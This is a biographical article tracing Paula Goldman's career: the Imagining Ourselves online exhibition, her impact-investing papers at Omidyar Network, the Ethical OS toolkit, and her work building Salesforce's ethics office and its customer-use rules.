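# Paula Goldman: career from Omidyar Network to Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer

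## Education, early work abroad and the women's museum project

Paula Goldman is a technology executive who has been Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer of Salesforce since January 2019. Salesforce is a US company that sells businesses software for managing customers, sales and service. It now also sells AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as resolving a customer's complaint, with limited human direction. Goldman's office sets rules for how the company builds its technology and how customers use it. She is also an executive vice president of product at Salesforce.

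Goldman's title was unusual when she took it. Salesforce (2018) announced her as its "first-ever" Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer. In a November 2021 podcast interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology as a Force for Good*, she said that ten years earlier it had been "fairly rare" to think of companies hiring people with titles like hers.

Goldman came to Salesforce from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm that makes both grants and for-profit investments. eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam founded it in 2004. She worked there first on impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a financial return, and later on the harms of technology. Before that, in her late twenties and early thirties, she ran a book and exhibition project about young women for a museum in San Francisco. Newspapers, book reviewers and an award juror wrote about the project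 while it was going on, so much of it is easy to check. Her degrees and her work abroad are harder to check, because most public information about them comes from short biographies, several of which her employers published.

### Degrees

Goldman has a BA with highest honors from the University of California, Berkeley, by Salesforce's account. Her subject was political economy, according to The Org's *Paula Goldman*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts. She then took a master's in public affairs at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, finishing in 2001. An alumni profile, Princeton University's *Motivating women to speak out* (2007), confirms the degree and adds that she studied there how art and culture can draw people into questions of public policy. (A review of her book, Foreword Reviews' *Imagining Ourselves*, puts the master's at Harvard, which is a mistake.)

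Goldman then enrolled in Harvard's doctoral program in social anthropology, thinking that her museum project would take one year. It took more than four, and by March 2006 she had gone on leave from Harvard to finish it, as she told Renee Batti, news editor of the Almanac, a local newspaper south of San Francisco. Princeton University still described her PhD as unfinished in October 2007, but biographies from her Omidyar years onward list it as complete.

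Only descriptions of Goldman's dissertation are available. Biographies say it dealt with "how unorthodox ideas become mainstream," but they don't give its title or year, or say which ideas she studied and what she concluded. In an interview on Salesforce's website, Goldman said that part of earning the degree was studying how ideas become mainstream and how movements grow. She connected this with her present job, saying that dealing with the risks of technology is partly a matter of changing norms, inside a company and then in an industry and a society.

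### Work in Bosnia, Kenya and India

Nearly every account of Goldman mentions her time abroad, though the wording varies. Salesforce credited her with "extensive entrepreneurial experience managing frontier market businesses" (frontier markets are poorer economies with little foreign investment), citing an affordable private school in rural India and a "micro-enterprise syndicate" (a group of very small businesses) in post-war Bosnia. SVOD's *Paula Goldman*, a biography on an investment conference's site, had already used much the same sentence when she was at Omidyar.

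Before Goldman joined an investment firm, people who wrote about her described this period as humanitarian or civic work. Batti wrote in 2006 of her "studies and humanitarian work" in post-war Bosnia, Kenya and India. Princeton University mentioned programs in conflict resolution, human rights and community building. Archimuse's *Paula Goldman*, a 2007 conference biography, does not mention business and describes her as someone who uses art, literature and film as "forms of cultural advocacy" and who has worked with women's groups and agencies from Bosnia, Latin America, Africa and South Asia.

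Both versions could be true, since a low-cost private school is both a business and a development project. But neither names the school or the Bosnian group, or gives dates or the number of pupils or businesses, so it is hard to tell how large a part Goldman played. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, she described her role at the school more modestly than Salesforce does. She said that she spent a lot of time on "mission-driven startups" straight after college and that in India she had been "working with" the school, whereas Salesforce says she managed it. She was interested in how technology could open up opportunity for the students, many of whom, she said, now work in technology in India. No outside account of the school confirms or contradicts this.

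Back in the United States, she developed programming for WorldLink Television and helped lead a film project meant to build ties between San Francisco's Jewish and Muslim groups. She had concluded from her time in Bosnia, Kenya and India that "to change a society, one must work through the culture," as Batti recorded. Her project over the next several years was an attempt to do that.

### Imagining Ourselves

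In the fall of 2001 Goldman was 26 and just out of graduate school. Because of safety concerns, she had given up a fellowship to go to Israel and Palestine and write a book about peacemaking. She told Batti that the turning point was a Sunday breakfast with Denise Dunning, a friend from graduate school, when they talked about women they knew who had started nonprofits or taken on leading roles in their communities. Goldman came to think that these stories belonged together, and she proposed an anthology. Women of her generation could pursue goals that might have been out of reach a few decades earlier, but she thought the public had not recognized their story or identified their leaders.

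She was then volunteering at the International Museum of Women in San Francisco, and she took the idea there. The museum brought her into its offices to work on it and later hired her. The museum had no building. According to The Feminist Institute's *The Evolution of the International Museum of Women*, it began in 1985 as the Women's Heritage Museum, and from 1997 its board planned a permanent home in the Presidio, a former army post in the city. The building project ran into difficulties, and in 2005 the museum abandoned it and moved to digital exhibitions only. Goldman's project, by then some years old, became the first of these exhibitions.

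Goldman and her mostly volunteer colleagues had their own reasons for going online. While collecting material for the book, they decided that the women they wanted to reach were surrounded by images and kept in touch through technology. They thought they couldn't speak to these women in their own voice through a book alone. The size of the response was another reason. "We realized we had more than a book," Goldman told J. Weekly, a Bay Area newspaper, in 2006.

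Goldman asked women's and community groups around the world to solicit writing and artwork from women in their 20s and 30s in answer to the question "What defines your generation of women?" According to Princeton University, more than 3,000 women from 105 countries submitted essays, photographs, paintings and poetry. A Canadian woman of Indian and Pakistani descent showed her struggle to find her identity through pictures she had taken on a pilgrimage to Mecca. Foreword Reviews is more careful about the total, counting more than 3,000 replies but only 800 formal submissions. If that is right, the usual figure of 3,000 includes many women who replied without sending in a finished piece.

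New World Library published the 239-page anthology in 2006. The library record for Goldman and Abiola's *Imagining ourselves* (2006) lists Hafsat Abiola, a Nigerian activist, alongside Goldman, and the novelist Isabel Allende wrote the foreword. Sources differ on how many women are in it. Batti put the number at about 120. J. Weekly reported 105 pieces from women in 57 countries, and both Foreword Reviews and Publishers Weekly's *Imagining Ourselves* also give 105. The lower number has more support, but responses also came from 105 countries, so one reporter could have confused the two figures and others repeated the mistake.

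Contributors included the novelist Zadie Smith, the singer Ani DiFranco, the figure skater Oksana Baiul and Queen Rania of Jordan, but most were not famous. J. Weekly found some of the most moving stories among the unknown writers, who included a human rights activist in Colombia and the daughter of a Somali camel farmer. The subjects ranged from juggling work and family to domestic violence, HIV/AIDS and female circumcision. Abiola contributed an interview with a young woman whom an Islamic court had sentenced to death by stoning for having a baby outside marriage.

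The free online exhibition opened on March 8, 2006, International Women's Day, with text in several languages. Batti reported that the whole project then included work by about 420 women. The museum originally planned to run the exhibition until June and change its content each month, from love and relationships to money, then culture and conflict, then the future. But Goldman was still adding material in the fall of 2007, and the museum intended to leave the site up indefinitely. The project also included more than 100 events in over thirty countries.

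Alongside the art, the site had discussion forums, which the museum monitored. Women there talked about relationships with men, how a woman's looks affect her sense of who she is, and feeling overwhelmed by the number of choices open to them. Goldman wanted these discussions to lead to action. At a conference in San Francisco in April 2007, she demonstrated the site's "action opportunities", which the museum had arranged with advocacy organizations, according to the program for Goldman's *Engaging a Global Audience Online* (2007). Princeton University reported one case in which this worked. After a discussion of the health complications that women in some countries suffer after giving birth, visitors clicked through to maternal health organizations, gave money and signed up for mailing lists. The university did not report how many did so or how much they gave.

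In Long and King's *Is a Virtual Museum Still a Museum* (2011), an interview in a journal for exhibition professionals, Long described the exhibition as "entirely user-generated, without traditional curatorial input". Catherine King, the museum's vice president for exhibitions and programs, replied that the question of identity had often come up in the early days. Long's description is slightly exaggerated, because although contributors supplied the content, Goldman's team chose roughly one response in thirty for the book, and she continued to curate the website after the launch.

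Claims that it was the first are also too strong. Goldman told Batti that "to our knowledge" it was the first worldwide online exhibit ever. But according to The Feminist Institute, the museum itself had put digital companions to two of its physical exhibitions on the web in 2000 and 2001, and people could presumably view those from anywhere. Salesforce's later description, "one of the world's first online museums", is easier to defend.

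### Who visited, and who took part

The Feminist Institute gives the audience as about one million visitors from nearly 200 countries in less than a year, and about 16 million hits. A hit is a request for a single file, so one page with many pictures produces many hits, and the number of visitors is the more useful figure. Both figures come from an article that Goldman published in the journal *Museum International* in 2007. Global Fund for Women, the charity that merged with the museum in 2014, repeats the number of visitors, but as the museum's successor it is hardly an independent source.

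The figure of a million website visitors has also changed meaning as people repeated it. SVOD's biography of Goldman turned it into "more than a million participants" across the website, the book, travelling exhibits and events. The award juror who wrote about her in 2007 credited her with giving voice to over a million women. Hundreds of women contributed, or about three thousand if every reply to the call counts, plus those who wrote in the forums. A million visitors was already a large audience for an online museum in 2006.

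In her introduction to the anthology, Goldman acknowledged that most of the contributors belonged to the middle or upper-middle classes of their countries and had access to technology and schooling. "They are not the voices of the poor and underprivileged," she wrote. She defended the book because she thought these women represented a significant moment in the history of women's lives. The way the project worked made the skew likely. A woman had to hear of the call through an organized group and have the schooling and time to answer it, and she needed the internet to join the conversation afterwards. This is a serious limit for a project about what defines a generation of a billion women. It matters less if the aim was the one Goldman gave J. Weekly, to connect women in their 20s and 30s and inspire them to make changes.

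### The 2007 award

In October 2007 Goldman won the Social Impact Award of the Anita Borg Institute for Women and Technology. One juror explained the choice that month in a blog post, *Anita Borg Social Impact Award* (2007). The juror thought the jury had played safe in earlier years and in effect given prizes for lifetime achievement. This time both leading candidates had taken a risk and were at an early enough stage for the award to help them. Goldman narrowly beat Elisa Camahort and her team at BlogHer, a network of women bloggers. The juror admired Goldman for having "persevered against great odds" and thought even better of her after meeting her.

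Her biographies also list a Muse Award from the American Association of Museums, but sources differ on its date and what it recognized. SVOD dates it to 2008 and treats it as recognition of Imagining Ourselves. The Feminist Institute and Global Fund for Women both say the museum won a Muse Award in 2009 for innovation in digital exhibitions generally. By that year, the museum had opened two more exhibitions under another curator, Masum Momaya. There may have been two awards, or one of the dates may be wrong.

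Many of the online exhibition's interactive features no longer work. Since 2021, The Feminist Institute has been archiving the exhibition along with the museum's other online shows.

### Teaching

After the museum project, Goldman taught at UC Berkeley and at Mills College, a small college in Oakland, according to Salesforce and SVOD, neither of which names a department or course. The only dates, 2008 to 2009 for Berkeley and 2009 for Mills, come from her profile on The Org, which is weak evidence. She later returned to Berkeley as one of the first Social Impact Fellows at its Haas School of Business, in 2015 and 2016 according to The Org, when she was already working at Omidyar Network.

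## Omidyar Network: impact investing, then the harms of technology

Goldman's biographies do not give the date she joined Omidyar Network. The earliest dated record of her there is from spring 2012, when she was a director. Open Philanthropy's *Meeting on May 16, 2012 between the Omidyar Network, Good Ventures* (2012) lists her among six Omidyar staff who explained the firm's methods to Cari Tuna, president of the foundation Good Ventures, and Elie Hassenfeld, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

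By 2013 she was Senior Director of Knowledge and Advocacy, the title under her name in the foreword to CASE at Duke's *Impact Investing 2.0* (2013), a study that Omidyar Network helped pay for. She still held that title in 2014, when Nick Aster recorded his *SOCAP14 Interview* with her. According to The Org, she also spent 2014 as executive director of the U.S. National Advisory Board on Impact Investing and became a vice president of Omidyar Network in January 2015. The promotion probably came later, because Omidyar Network still called her "senior director and global lead for impact investing" when she discussed the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative on the radio, and that initiative was not announced until December 2015. Emerge America lists her as a vice president with the same responsibility for impact investing. By the spring of 2018 she was a vice president running the firm's work on the harms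 of technology.

Much of her job in the first period was to change how other investors behaved. She did this partly through two papers she wrote with colleagues. It is hard to say which ideas in them were hers, and Matt Bannick, the managing partner, did most of the explaining at the 2012 meeting.

### Building industries

In 2012 many investors new to impact investing were looking for fairly mature businesses that offered both a social benefit and a good return, but there weren't enough of them. In *Priming the Pump*, Bannick and Goldman blamed the way investors judged one firm at a time. A company that makes solar lanterns might reach thousands of children who have no light to study by. If it also proves that such a business can work, competitors follow, and the industry might reach millions. Bannick and Goldman therefore defined a firm's total social impact as its direct impact plus its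 impact on its sector. They argued that investors who ignore the second part put too little money into the firms that start new industries.

They thought that an industry serving poor customers needs three kinds of organization:

- Innovators try out a model before anyone knows whether it can pay. Grameen Bank, the microfinance pioneer in Bangladesh, took 15 years to reach its first million customers.
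- Scalers enter once the model works and grow fast on commercial capital. Equitas, an Indian microfinance firm founded almost thirty years after Grameen, reached a million customers in under five years.
- Infrastructure organizations supply what every firm needs and none wants to pay for alone. Indian microfinance had no credit bureau, so lenders could not easily see what a borrower already owed elsewhere, and Bannick and Goldman thought this contributed to the debt crisis in the state of Andhra Pradesh.

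Most of the money went to scalers. J.P. Morgan and the Global Impact Investing Network had forecast that impact investments in the developing world would reach $400 billion to $1 trillion within a decade. Bannick and Goldman estimated that early-stage companies serving disadvantaged people received perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year. They said this was a rough estimate, based on the activity of a handful of leading investors. But if the forecast was roughly right, early-stage companies would be getting less than a tenth of the money even if the estimate was ten times too low.

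They doubted that the usual sources would fill the gap. Commercial funds invest late, foundations buy very few company shares, and development banks often reward staff for how much money they move, which makes small deals unattractive. They had more hope for rich people with a business background, and named Pierre Omidyar as one example.

Investors who fund innovators usually accept a lower return, which is a form of subsidy. This made Bannick and Goldman uneasy, because a grant to one mobile-money company and not to its rivals may help the worse company win. They answered that some markets do not exist yet, so a subsidy cannot distort them. M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-payment service, started with a grant from the British government, and microfinance absorbed more than a billion dollars of subsidy before it could support itself. Both succeeded, however, and a fair test would also count the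 subsidized firms that failed.

### "Across the Returns Continuum"

The second paper turned this into a procedure. Goldman wrote it with Bannick, Michael Kubzansky and Yasemin Saltuk for the Winter 2017 issue of the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It came out on November 22, 2016, according to NextBillion's *New Report for Impact Investors Offers Strategies* (2016).

Omidyar Network's staff first confirmed that a proposed investment would do some direct good. They then estimated its financial return and its effect on the market as a whole. A company could affect its market by pioneering a model, supplying infrastructure, or getting governments to change policy. The further the expected return fell below a commercial one (what an ordinary investor would accept for the same risk), the stronger the case for market impact had to be.

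| Category | What Omidyar Network expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Commercial return, alongside commercial co-investors | Dailyhunt, a news and e-book app in Indian languages |
| A2 | Commercial return, but no commercial co-investors | Ruma, which sells payment services through small-business owners in Indonesia |
| B1 | A positive return, but too low for the risk | MicroEnsure, insurance for low-income families in Africa and Asia |
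| B2 | Mainly to get its money back | Suyo, which helps poor families in Colombia formalize ownership of property |
| C1 | A grant; the recipient will earn 80–100% of its costs | DonorsChoose, where donors fund classroom supplies |
| C2 | A grant; the recipient will earn 20–80% of its costs | None given |
| C3 | A grant; the recipient will earn 20% of its costs or less | Open Government Partnership |

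Every firm or grantee in categories B and C had to show market impact, but category A firms did not. The scheme had changed since 2012, when Bannick described an earlier version to Tuna and Hassenfeld. In that version, category B included deals in which Omidyar Network expected a commercial return and other investors did not. By 2016 those deals were in A2, and B covered only firms from which Omidyar Network expected less than a commercial return.

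MFX is an example of this procedure. Microfinance lenders often borrow in dollars or euros and lend in local currency. Suppose a lender borrows $1 million when a dollar costs 50 units of local currency, and lends out all 50 million units. If the currency then falls to 60 to the dollar, the lender needs 60 million units to repay its debt, but its borrowers still owe only 50 million plus interest. A hedge is a contract that protects the lender against this loss. Few financial institutions sold hedges for these currencies, and those that did often demanded heavy collateral. Omidyar Network, the microfinance investor Accion and others set up MFX to sell such hedges.

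MFX had a clear direct benefit, since it would make lenders safer. Trading in rarely used currencies is expensive, so the expected return was modest by design, which ruled out category A. MFX was also a for-profit company whose investors hoped to get their money back, so the funding was not a grant. That left category B, for which Omidyar Network needed a reason to think that MFX would help the whole market. MFX qualified because it was infrastructure that any microfinance lender could use, including competitors of the ones Omidyar Network had backed. The paper calls MFX "subcommercial" without placing it in B1 or B2. When the paper was written, MFX had helped to hedge more than $1 billion of microfinance capital and had removed the collateral burden, partly through a partnership with a US government agency.

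MFX is a favorable case because the amount hedged is easy to count and the gap in the market was obvious. Direct impact was harder to confirm at Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya that Omidyar Network backed in 2009. At the 2012 meeting, one of Goldman's colleagues said that studies had found strong effects on literacy but none on math. Hassenfeld asked how they could know that the schools had caused the gains, since parents who pay for a school may differ from those who don't. According to Open Philanthropy's record, Goldman conceded that there might be selection bias. But she said Omidyar Network chose companies where "impact is baked into the product," so growing revenue was a sign of growing impact, and parents were choosing Bridge. Revenue does show that parents prefer the school to the alternatives, but it is weak evidence of how much more their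 children learn there, which was Hassenfeld's question.

The four authors acknowledged other weaknesses. Market impact was much harder to predict than returns, their method for setting a commercial benchmark was "fairly ad hoc," and some B investments had earned more than some A investments. They also worried about lazy investing, which meant excusing a badly run company with vague claims about its effect on the market.

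### How often do the poorest need concessions?

The four authors thought that good returns and social impact go together in many cases, "perhaps even most," and that investors should accept lower returns only in limited circumstances. Neichin and Isenberg (2017), in *Sorry, 'Feel Good' Investors*, praised the article as honest and said every serious impact investor should read it. But as directors of Ceniarth, an investment office that works in poor regions, they thought investors there often had to accept lower returns.

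Their main example was a loan to One Acre Fund, a nonprofit that works with small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa. Ceniarth had wanted to lend on closer to market terms, to make the field more commercial. Andrew Youn, One Acre Fund's co-founder, told them that many investors were already seeking reasonable returns with deep impact, and that they would do more good by taking more risk for less return. After another year of experimental lending, they agreed and lent $2 million at well below the market rate.

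Much of this is compatible with the Omidyar article, which has a category for below-market investments. Its four authors described meeting excellent entrepreneurs who needed more patience than a commercial investor would give. They made concessions the exception because subsidies can distort a market and a profitable company can raise the capital to reach many more people.

I think the remaining disagreement is about what can justify a concession. Neichin and Isenberg justified theirs by the extra income farmers would get. Under the Omidyar scheme that would not normally be enough, because even a grant had to be likely to affect the market. This rule is reasonable for an investor who wants to start industries, but it is poorly suited to places where people are so poor or so scattered that no industry is ever likely to serve them at a profit. Neither one loan nor the Omidyar article, which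 has no figures for returns or impact by category, can show how common such places are.

Others have since made the point more forcefully. One essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review proposed getting rid of impact investing altogether, on the ground that investors who want impact but refuse concessions put little money into the space between charity and commerce. Ceniarth has continued to lend, and ImpactAlpha's *Seeking real-world outcomes, these families, foundations and funds are investing for impact* puts its total at $500 million over about a decade.

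### The turn to technology's harms

For most of its history, Omidyar Network assumed that connecting people through technology would do good. At the 2018 Techonomy technology conference, Goldman described how that view had changed. According to the transcript, Worth's *Ethics and Responsibility in Modern Technology*, she said the firm had put more than a billion dollars into mission-driven start-ups before it "started having humbling moments" about consequences that well-meaning founders had not foreseen. She said technology companies had got away with disrupting everything while they were underdogs, but they were now among the largest companies in the economy, and people were worried about elections and children's development.

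The firm responded with the Tech and Society Solutions Lab, which Goldman led, to help technologists prevent, reduce and correct the harms of what they build. *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* (Pardes, 2018) called the lab a year old in August 2018, which places its start in about the middle of 2017.

Some people were then saying that governments should regulate social media like tobacco. At a philanthropy conference that spring, Goldman said she preferred to compare the technology industry with car makers. Devex's *Humanitarians role in the risk and potential of tech* (2018) reported her saying that a movement funded by philanthropists had led car makers to compete on safety, and that she hoped philanthropists would do the same for technology. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so the remedy is to smoke less, whereas a car is useful and engineers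 can make it safer. But competition was only part of what made cars safer. Congress also passed a law in 1966 requiring federal safety standards, which Goldman's account, at least as Devex reported it, leaves out.

According to Omidyar Network, the Lab's partnerships and investments included the Center for Humane Technology, co-founded by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris; Data for Democracy, a community of data workers; and the TechEquity Collaborative, which campaigns for a fairer technology economy. Omidyar Network also paid for teaching materials that help companies work ethics into product development. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics released them on August 1, 2018, according to Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech* (2018). In London, Omidyar Network funded the think tank Doteveryone, which was exploring a trust mark for responsible technology.

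### The Ethical OS toolkit

The Lab's best-known product, the Ethical Operating System (Ethical OS), came out on August 7, 2018, according to JD Supra's *EthicalOS*. The Lab produced the free guide with the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto. Founders kept telling Goldman that they couldn't have predicted what happened with their companies. "Well actually, it's not that hard, you know?" she told the Techonomy audience.

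The guide contains 14 scenarios, a checklist of eight "risk zones" and seven strategies for acting on what a team finds. The Institute for the Future lists the zones as disinformation and propaganda; addiction; economic inequality; machine ethics and biased algorithms; state surveillance; control and sale of data; users' trust and understanding; and hateful or criminal actors.

The Mac Observer's *Silicon Valley Created an Ethical Guide* describes two scenarios from the guide. In one, a company like Facebook buys a major bank and starts providing social credit. In the other, facial recognition becomes an everyday tool for dating and shopping. A team building a shopping app that recognizes customers' faces could start with the second scenario, talk through what might go wrong, and then take its own app through the checklist. Goldman expected only one or two zones to apply to most companies.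 This team might find that its software misidentifies some groups of people more often than others, and that shops could sell the face data. It would then choose a strategy, write the safeguards into its product requirements document, which sets out what the engineers will build, and check them again before release.

Goldman wanted this to become as routine as security red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find weaknesses before others do. By launch, nearly 20 companies, schools and start-ups were trying the guide, including Mozilla. Some used it only to start conversations. Pardes reported that Techstars, which runs start-up accelerators, had begun using it to decide which start-ups to invest in. This was the most promising early use because it gave founders a financial reason to answer the questions well. But these examples all date from the launch and don't show that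 any product became safer.

The analogy with security is also imperfect, because a security breach tends to cost the company money, while many of the harms on the checklist fall on other people. Goldman told the Techonomy audience that venture capital firms still saw ethics as a public relations risk, when it was a business risk that affected regulation and hiring. A woman in the audience who had worked with venture capitalists objected that when she warned them about legal consequences, every one of them answered that by then they would have their money and be out. Goldman accepted that little would change if the people with the money didn't care, but she was more hopeful because employees had become surprisingly active, and companies short of engineers had to listen to them.

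Goldman also had a marketing problem, because people who heard the word "ethics" wanted to leave the room or thought it was someone else's job. She called herself "a movement builder by trade", having written her dissertation on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. She asked the audience for a name other than "ethical technologists" that technologists would be proud to use.

### Computer science courses, and what came after she left

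Goldman ended the Techonomy session with a story about an engineer who had presented an algorithm for helping police detect gang violence. When someone asked whether it could lead to civil rights problems, he answered, "I'm just an engineer." In October 2018, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies opened the Responsible Computer Science Challenge to reach such engineers earlier. The $3.5 million competition was for professors who would build ethics into undergraduate computer science courses.

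About three months later, Goldman left for Salesforce, where she already sat on the ethics advisory council. She had helped to start the competition but left before the partners announced its first winners in the spring of 2019. Sarah Drinkwater, who had run Google's start-up hub in London, succeeded her as the Lab's leader, according to CogX's *Sarah Drinkwater*.

In 2020 Omidyar Network replaced Ethical OS with the Ethical Explorer Pack, which kept the idea of eight risks to discuss. The change was probably meant to reach a different audience. Ethical OS had grown out of conversations with founders, while getAbstract's summary of a WIRED article on the new pack links it to a movement led by technology workers, who were far more alarmed about these risks than their chief executives. Goldman had noticed in 2018 that employees were the ones pushing, so it made sense to give them something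 they could use without waiting for their bosses.

The Institute for the Future also adapted the original guide for civil servants and published the new version as *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance* (2021). The playbook has five risk zones instead of eight, and a different foundation funded it.

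## Salesforce's ethics office and its rules for customers, 2018 to 2022

Goldman's job at Salesforce came out of a dispute there in the summer of 2018. That March, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had become a Salesforce customer. CBP bought three products to modernize its recruiting, "manage border activities" and deal with citizens online, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Within months, border authorities were separating migrant children from their parents under a Trump administration policy.

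In June, more than 650 Salesforce employees signed a letter asking chief executive Marc Benioff to re-examine the contract and speak out against CBP's practices. "We cannot cede responsibility for the use of the technology we create," they wrote, as Meyer reported in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). Emily Witt, a user researcher who helped write the letter, recalled that its writers also asked for policies on ethical use and changes in how the company designed its products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study of Salesforce.

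Benioff, who was on vacation, answered by memo on June 27. He called the separations immoral but refused to reconsider the contract, saying CBP was not using Salesforce's software for them, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). The same day, Salesforce pledged $1 million to help the families, including $250,000 it offered to RAICES, a Texas nonprofit working to reunite them. The executive director, Jonathan Ryan, replied that RAICES would take the money only if Salesforce ended the contract, and when Salesforce refused, he turned it down. He accused the company of trying to buy its "way out of ethical responsibility," as Bach reported in *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000* (2018). Some Salesforce customers, including Greenpeace International and the New York State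 Nurses Association, also called on it to drop CBP.

Salesforce said publicly that it was "not aware" of CBP using its services to separate families, which is a weaker claim than saying it had checked. Checking would not have settled the disagreement between Benioff and the employees, however. Recruiting software supports all of an agency's work, including work the supplier finds immoral. The employees thought this could make them complicit, while Benioff thought it mattered that the software had no part in the policy itself.

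Benioff announced the Office of Ethical and Humane Use in July 2018. He said he did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole" by dealing with each controversy as it came up. He told the news site Recode that every company would need "a structured conversation around humane use" and that Salesforce had previously lacked a way to have one.

Critics of the contract were not satisfied. In August, Benioff and other executives signed an open letter against the administration's immigration policies, and a campaigner at the digital rights group Fight for the Future called his signature "the ultimate hypocrisy." In *Salesforce CEO signs letter against immigration policies, while maintaining multimillion dollar contract* (2018), the group also urged speakers to pull out of Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff talked about Salesforce's philanthropy in his keynote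 there in September and did not address the criticism of the contract.

### From adviser to chief officer

Goldman was one of the first outside experts on the new Office's advisory council while she still ran the Lab at Omidyar Network. On December 10, 2018, Salesforce announced that she would head the Office from January 7, 2019, as a vice president reporting to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer. Prophet, whom Benioff had put in charge of setting up the Office, had talked with some of the employees about their letter in June. He said Goldman had impressed him on the council. Pulse's *Salesforce is hiring its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use officer* described her appointment in the context of a year of protests by technology workers over military and immigration contracts.

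Salesforce had done much of the groundwork before Goldman started. Prophet's staff and a consultancy, Principia, drew up a shortlist of principles from human rights agreements, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Salesforce then asked all 30,000 employees to rank them. The top five were human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. The World Economic Forum dates the principles to August 2018 and the employee survey to October, so the August version was probably a draft. Goldman could have contributed only as an adviser at that stage. In Salesforce (2020) she credited the equality team with "an incredible foundation," including a framework that employees had shaped.

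Goldman first had to build a team and decide what it should cover. She looked for people already working on ethics in the company, such as Kathy Baxter, who had been developing an ethical AI practice since 2016. The Office later moved from the equality department to the part of the company that plans products, which brought Goldman closer to the people who decided what Salesforce would build. By 2021 she was in charge of Baxter's practice, the staff who wrote rules for customers, and the teams for accessibility and inclusive design.

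### How the Office made a rule

The World Economic Forum's case study is the fullest account of the Office's methods, but it is not independent. Two of its four lead authors worked on Salesforce's ethics team, and Salesforce had lent the Forum two employees, at its own expense, to lead the initiative behind the study. Another lead author, Brian Green, came from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, which collaborated on the study. Green had also co-written the Center's 2018 teaching materials, which a grant from Goldman's Lab made possible (Vallor, Green and Raicu, *Ethics in Tech Practice*, 2018).

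The case study may describe the procedures accurately, but its authors had little incentive to look for cases in which the procedures failed, and they don't mention any recommendation that executives turned down. When the study came out, Salesforce (2022) said that its approach had "attracted the attention of the World Economic Forum" but didn't mention that its own staff had helped to write the study.

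According to the case study, a new rule for customers starts with a concern, which may come from the Office's own research or from an employee. Employees can use email, a Slack channel, a private consultation or a confidential portal. The Office's staff judge how severe and widespread the harm could be, and check whether an existing policy already deals with it. If none does, they investigate five questions:

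1. How directly does the use of Salesforce's technology contribute to the harm?
2. How strongly does it conflict with the company's values and principles?
3. How much would the proposed action do to prevent or reduce the harm?
4. What legal and political issues does it raise around the world?
5. What are other leading technology companies doing?

They consult outside experts, advocacy groups and people the rule would affect, then take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the advisory council. The subcommittee usually needs several meetings and further research to agree. If company executives then approve the rule, it goes into the acceptable use policy, the part of the software contract that lists what customers may not do with the product. The Office then works with sales staff, lawyers and others to tell customers about the rule, and tries to help those who are breaking it to comply.

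The advisory council consists of executives, front-line employees and outside experts, such as human rights advocates and AI ethics researchers. The full council meets every quarter, and smaller groups meet more often. Salesforce pays the outside experts and the employees below vice president for their time, and says the pay should not stop them from holding the company to account. The council advises Goldman's staff but has no power to enforce its view. The staff's recommendations go to the co-chief executives, who make the final decision.

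The Office is supposed to make rules about products, not individual customers. This protects customers from arbitrary treatment, since a rule has to apply to everyone who uses the product in the same way. It also means that employees who object to a particular customer, as the letter writers did in 2018, have to turn their objection into a general rule.

### Ethics in planning and product design

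Salesforce plans its work with a document called a V2MOM, which stands for vision, values, methods, obstacles and measures. The company, each team and each employee have one, and everyone in the company can read them. The company's V2MOM ranks its priorities, and by 2022 ethics and inclusion had been part of its top goal for several years. Goldman's staff used this to persuade product leaders to put specific ethical tasks into their own V2MOMs. A team might promise to submit a feature for ethical review, test whether an AI model works equally well for people of different ages and genders, or publish a model card, which describes a model's inputs, its outputs and when it works well. Goldman's office reported on progress every quarter to senior executives and a committee of the board.

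The V2MOM made ethics part of the system Salesforce already used to judge its staff. Teams may therefore concentrate on what is easy to count. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions*, an article on ethics staff at technology companies, describes a common attitude they face: "If we can't measure it, we can't fix it." The World Economic Forum reports that 4,900 new employees attended an ethics session over two years and that 14,000 people received the Office's newsletter. These figures measure the Office's reach inside the company, but not how often it changed a product.

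Marketers who use Salesforce's AI to choose content for customers see a warning flag on fields such as race, age and ZIP code, which could introduce bias. In 2020 the Office helped to design safeguards against discrimination for Work.com, a set of tools for employers during the pandemic, and to limit access to sensitive health and personal data to those who needed it. Goldman's own part in these features is not on record, though both came from teams that she led or worked with.

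The Office looked for such problems in workshops using Consequence Scanning, a method from Doteveryone, the London think tank that Omidyar Network had funded. A product team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a feature, then decides which to encourage and which to reduce. Witt, the letter writer, said in 2020 that she wanted teams to be able to grade the risks and hold back a product until they had fixed it. Neither Salesforce nor the World Economic Forum gives an example of the Office stopping a launch.

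### The gun rule

In April 2019, three months after Goldman started, Salesforce changed its acceptable use policy without an announcement. Customers worldwide could no longer use its services to sell certain guns and accessories online to private citizens, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce.com Won't Sell Software to Some Gun-Selling Companies*. The ban covered automatic and semi-automatic firearms, magazines that hold more than 10 rounds, and multi-burst trigger devices, which help a gun fire several shots in quick succession. BSR's *Promoting Gun Safety in Policies* adds 3D-printed guns. The rule applied to all new customers, and to what Salesforce called a small number of existing ones when their contracts expired.

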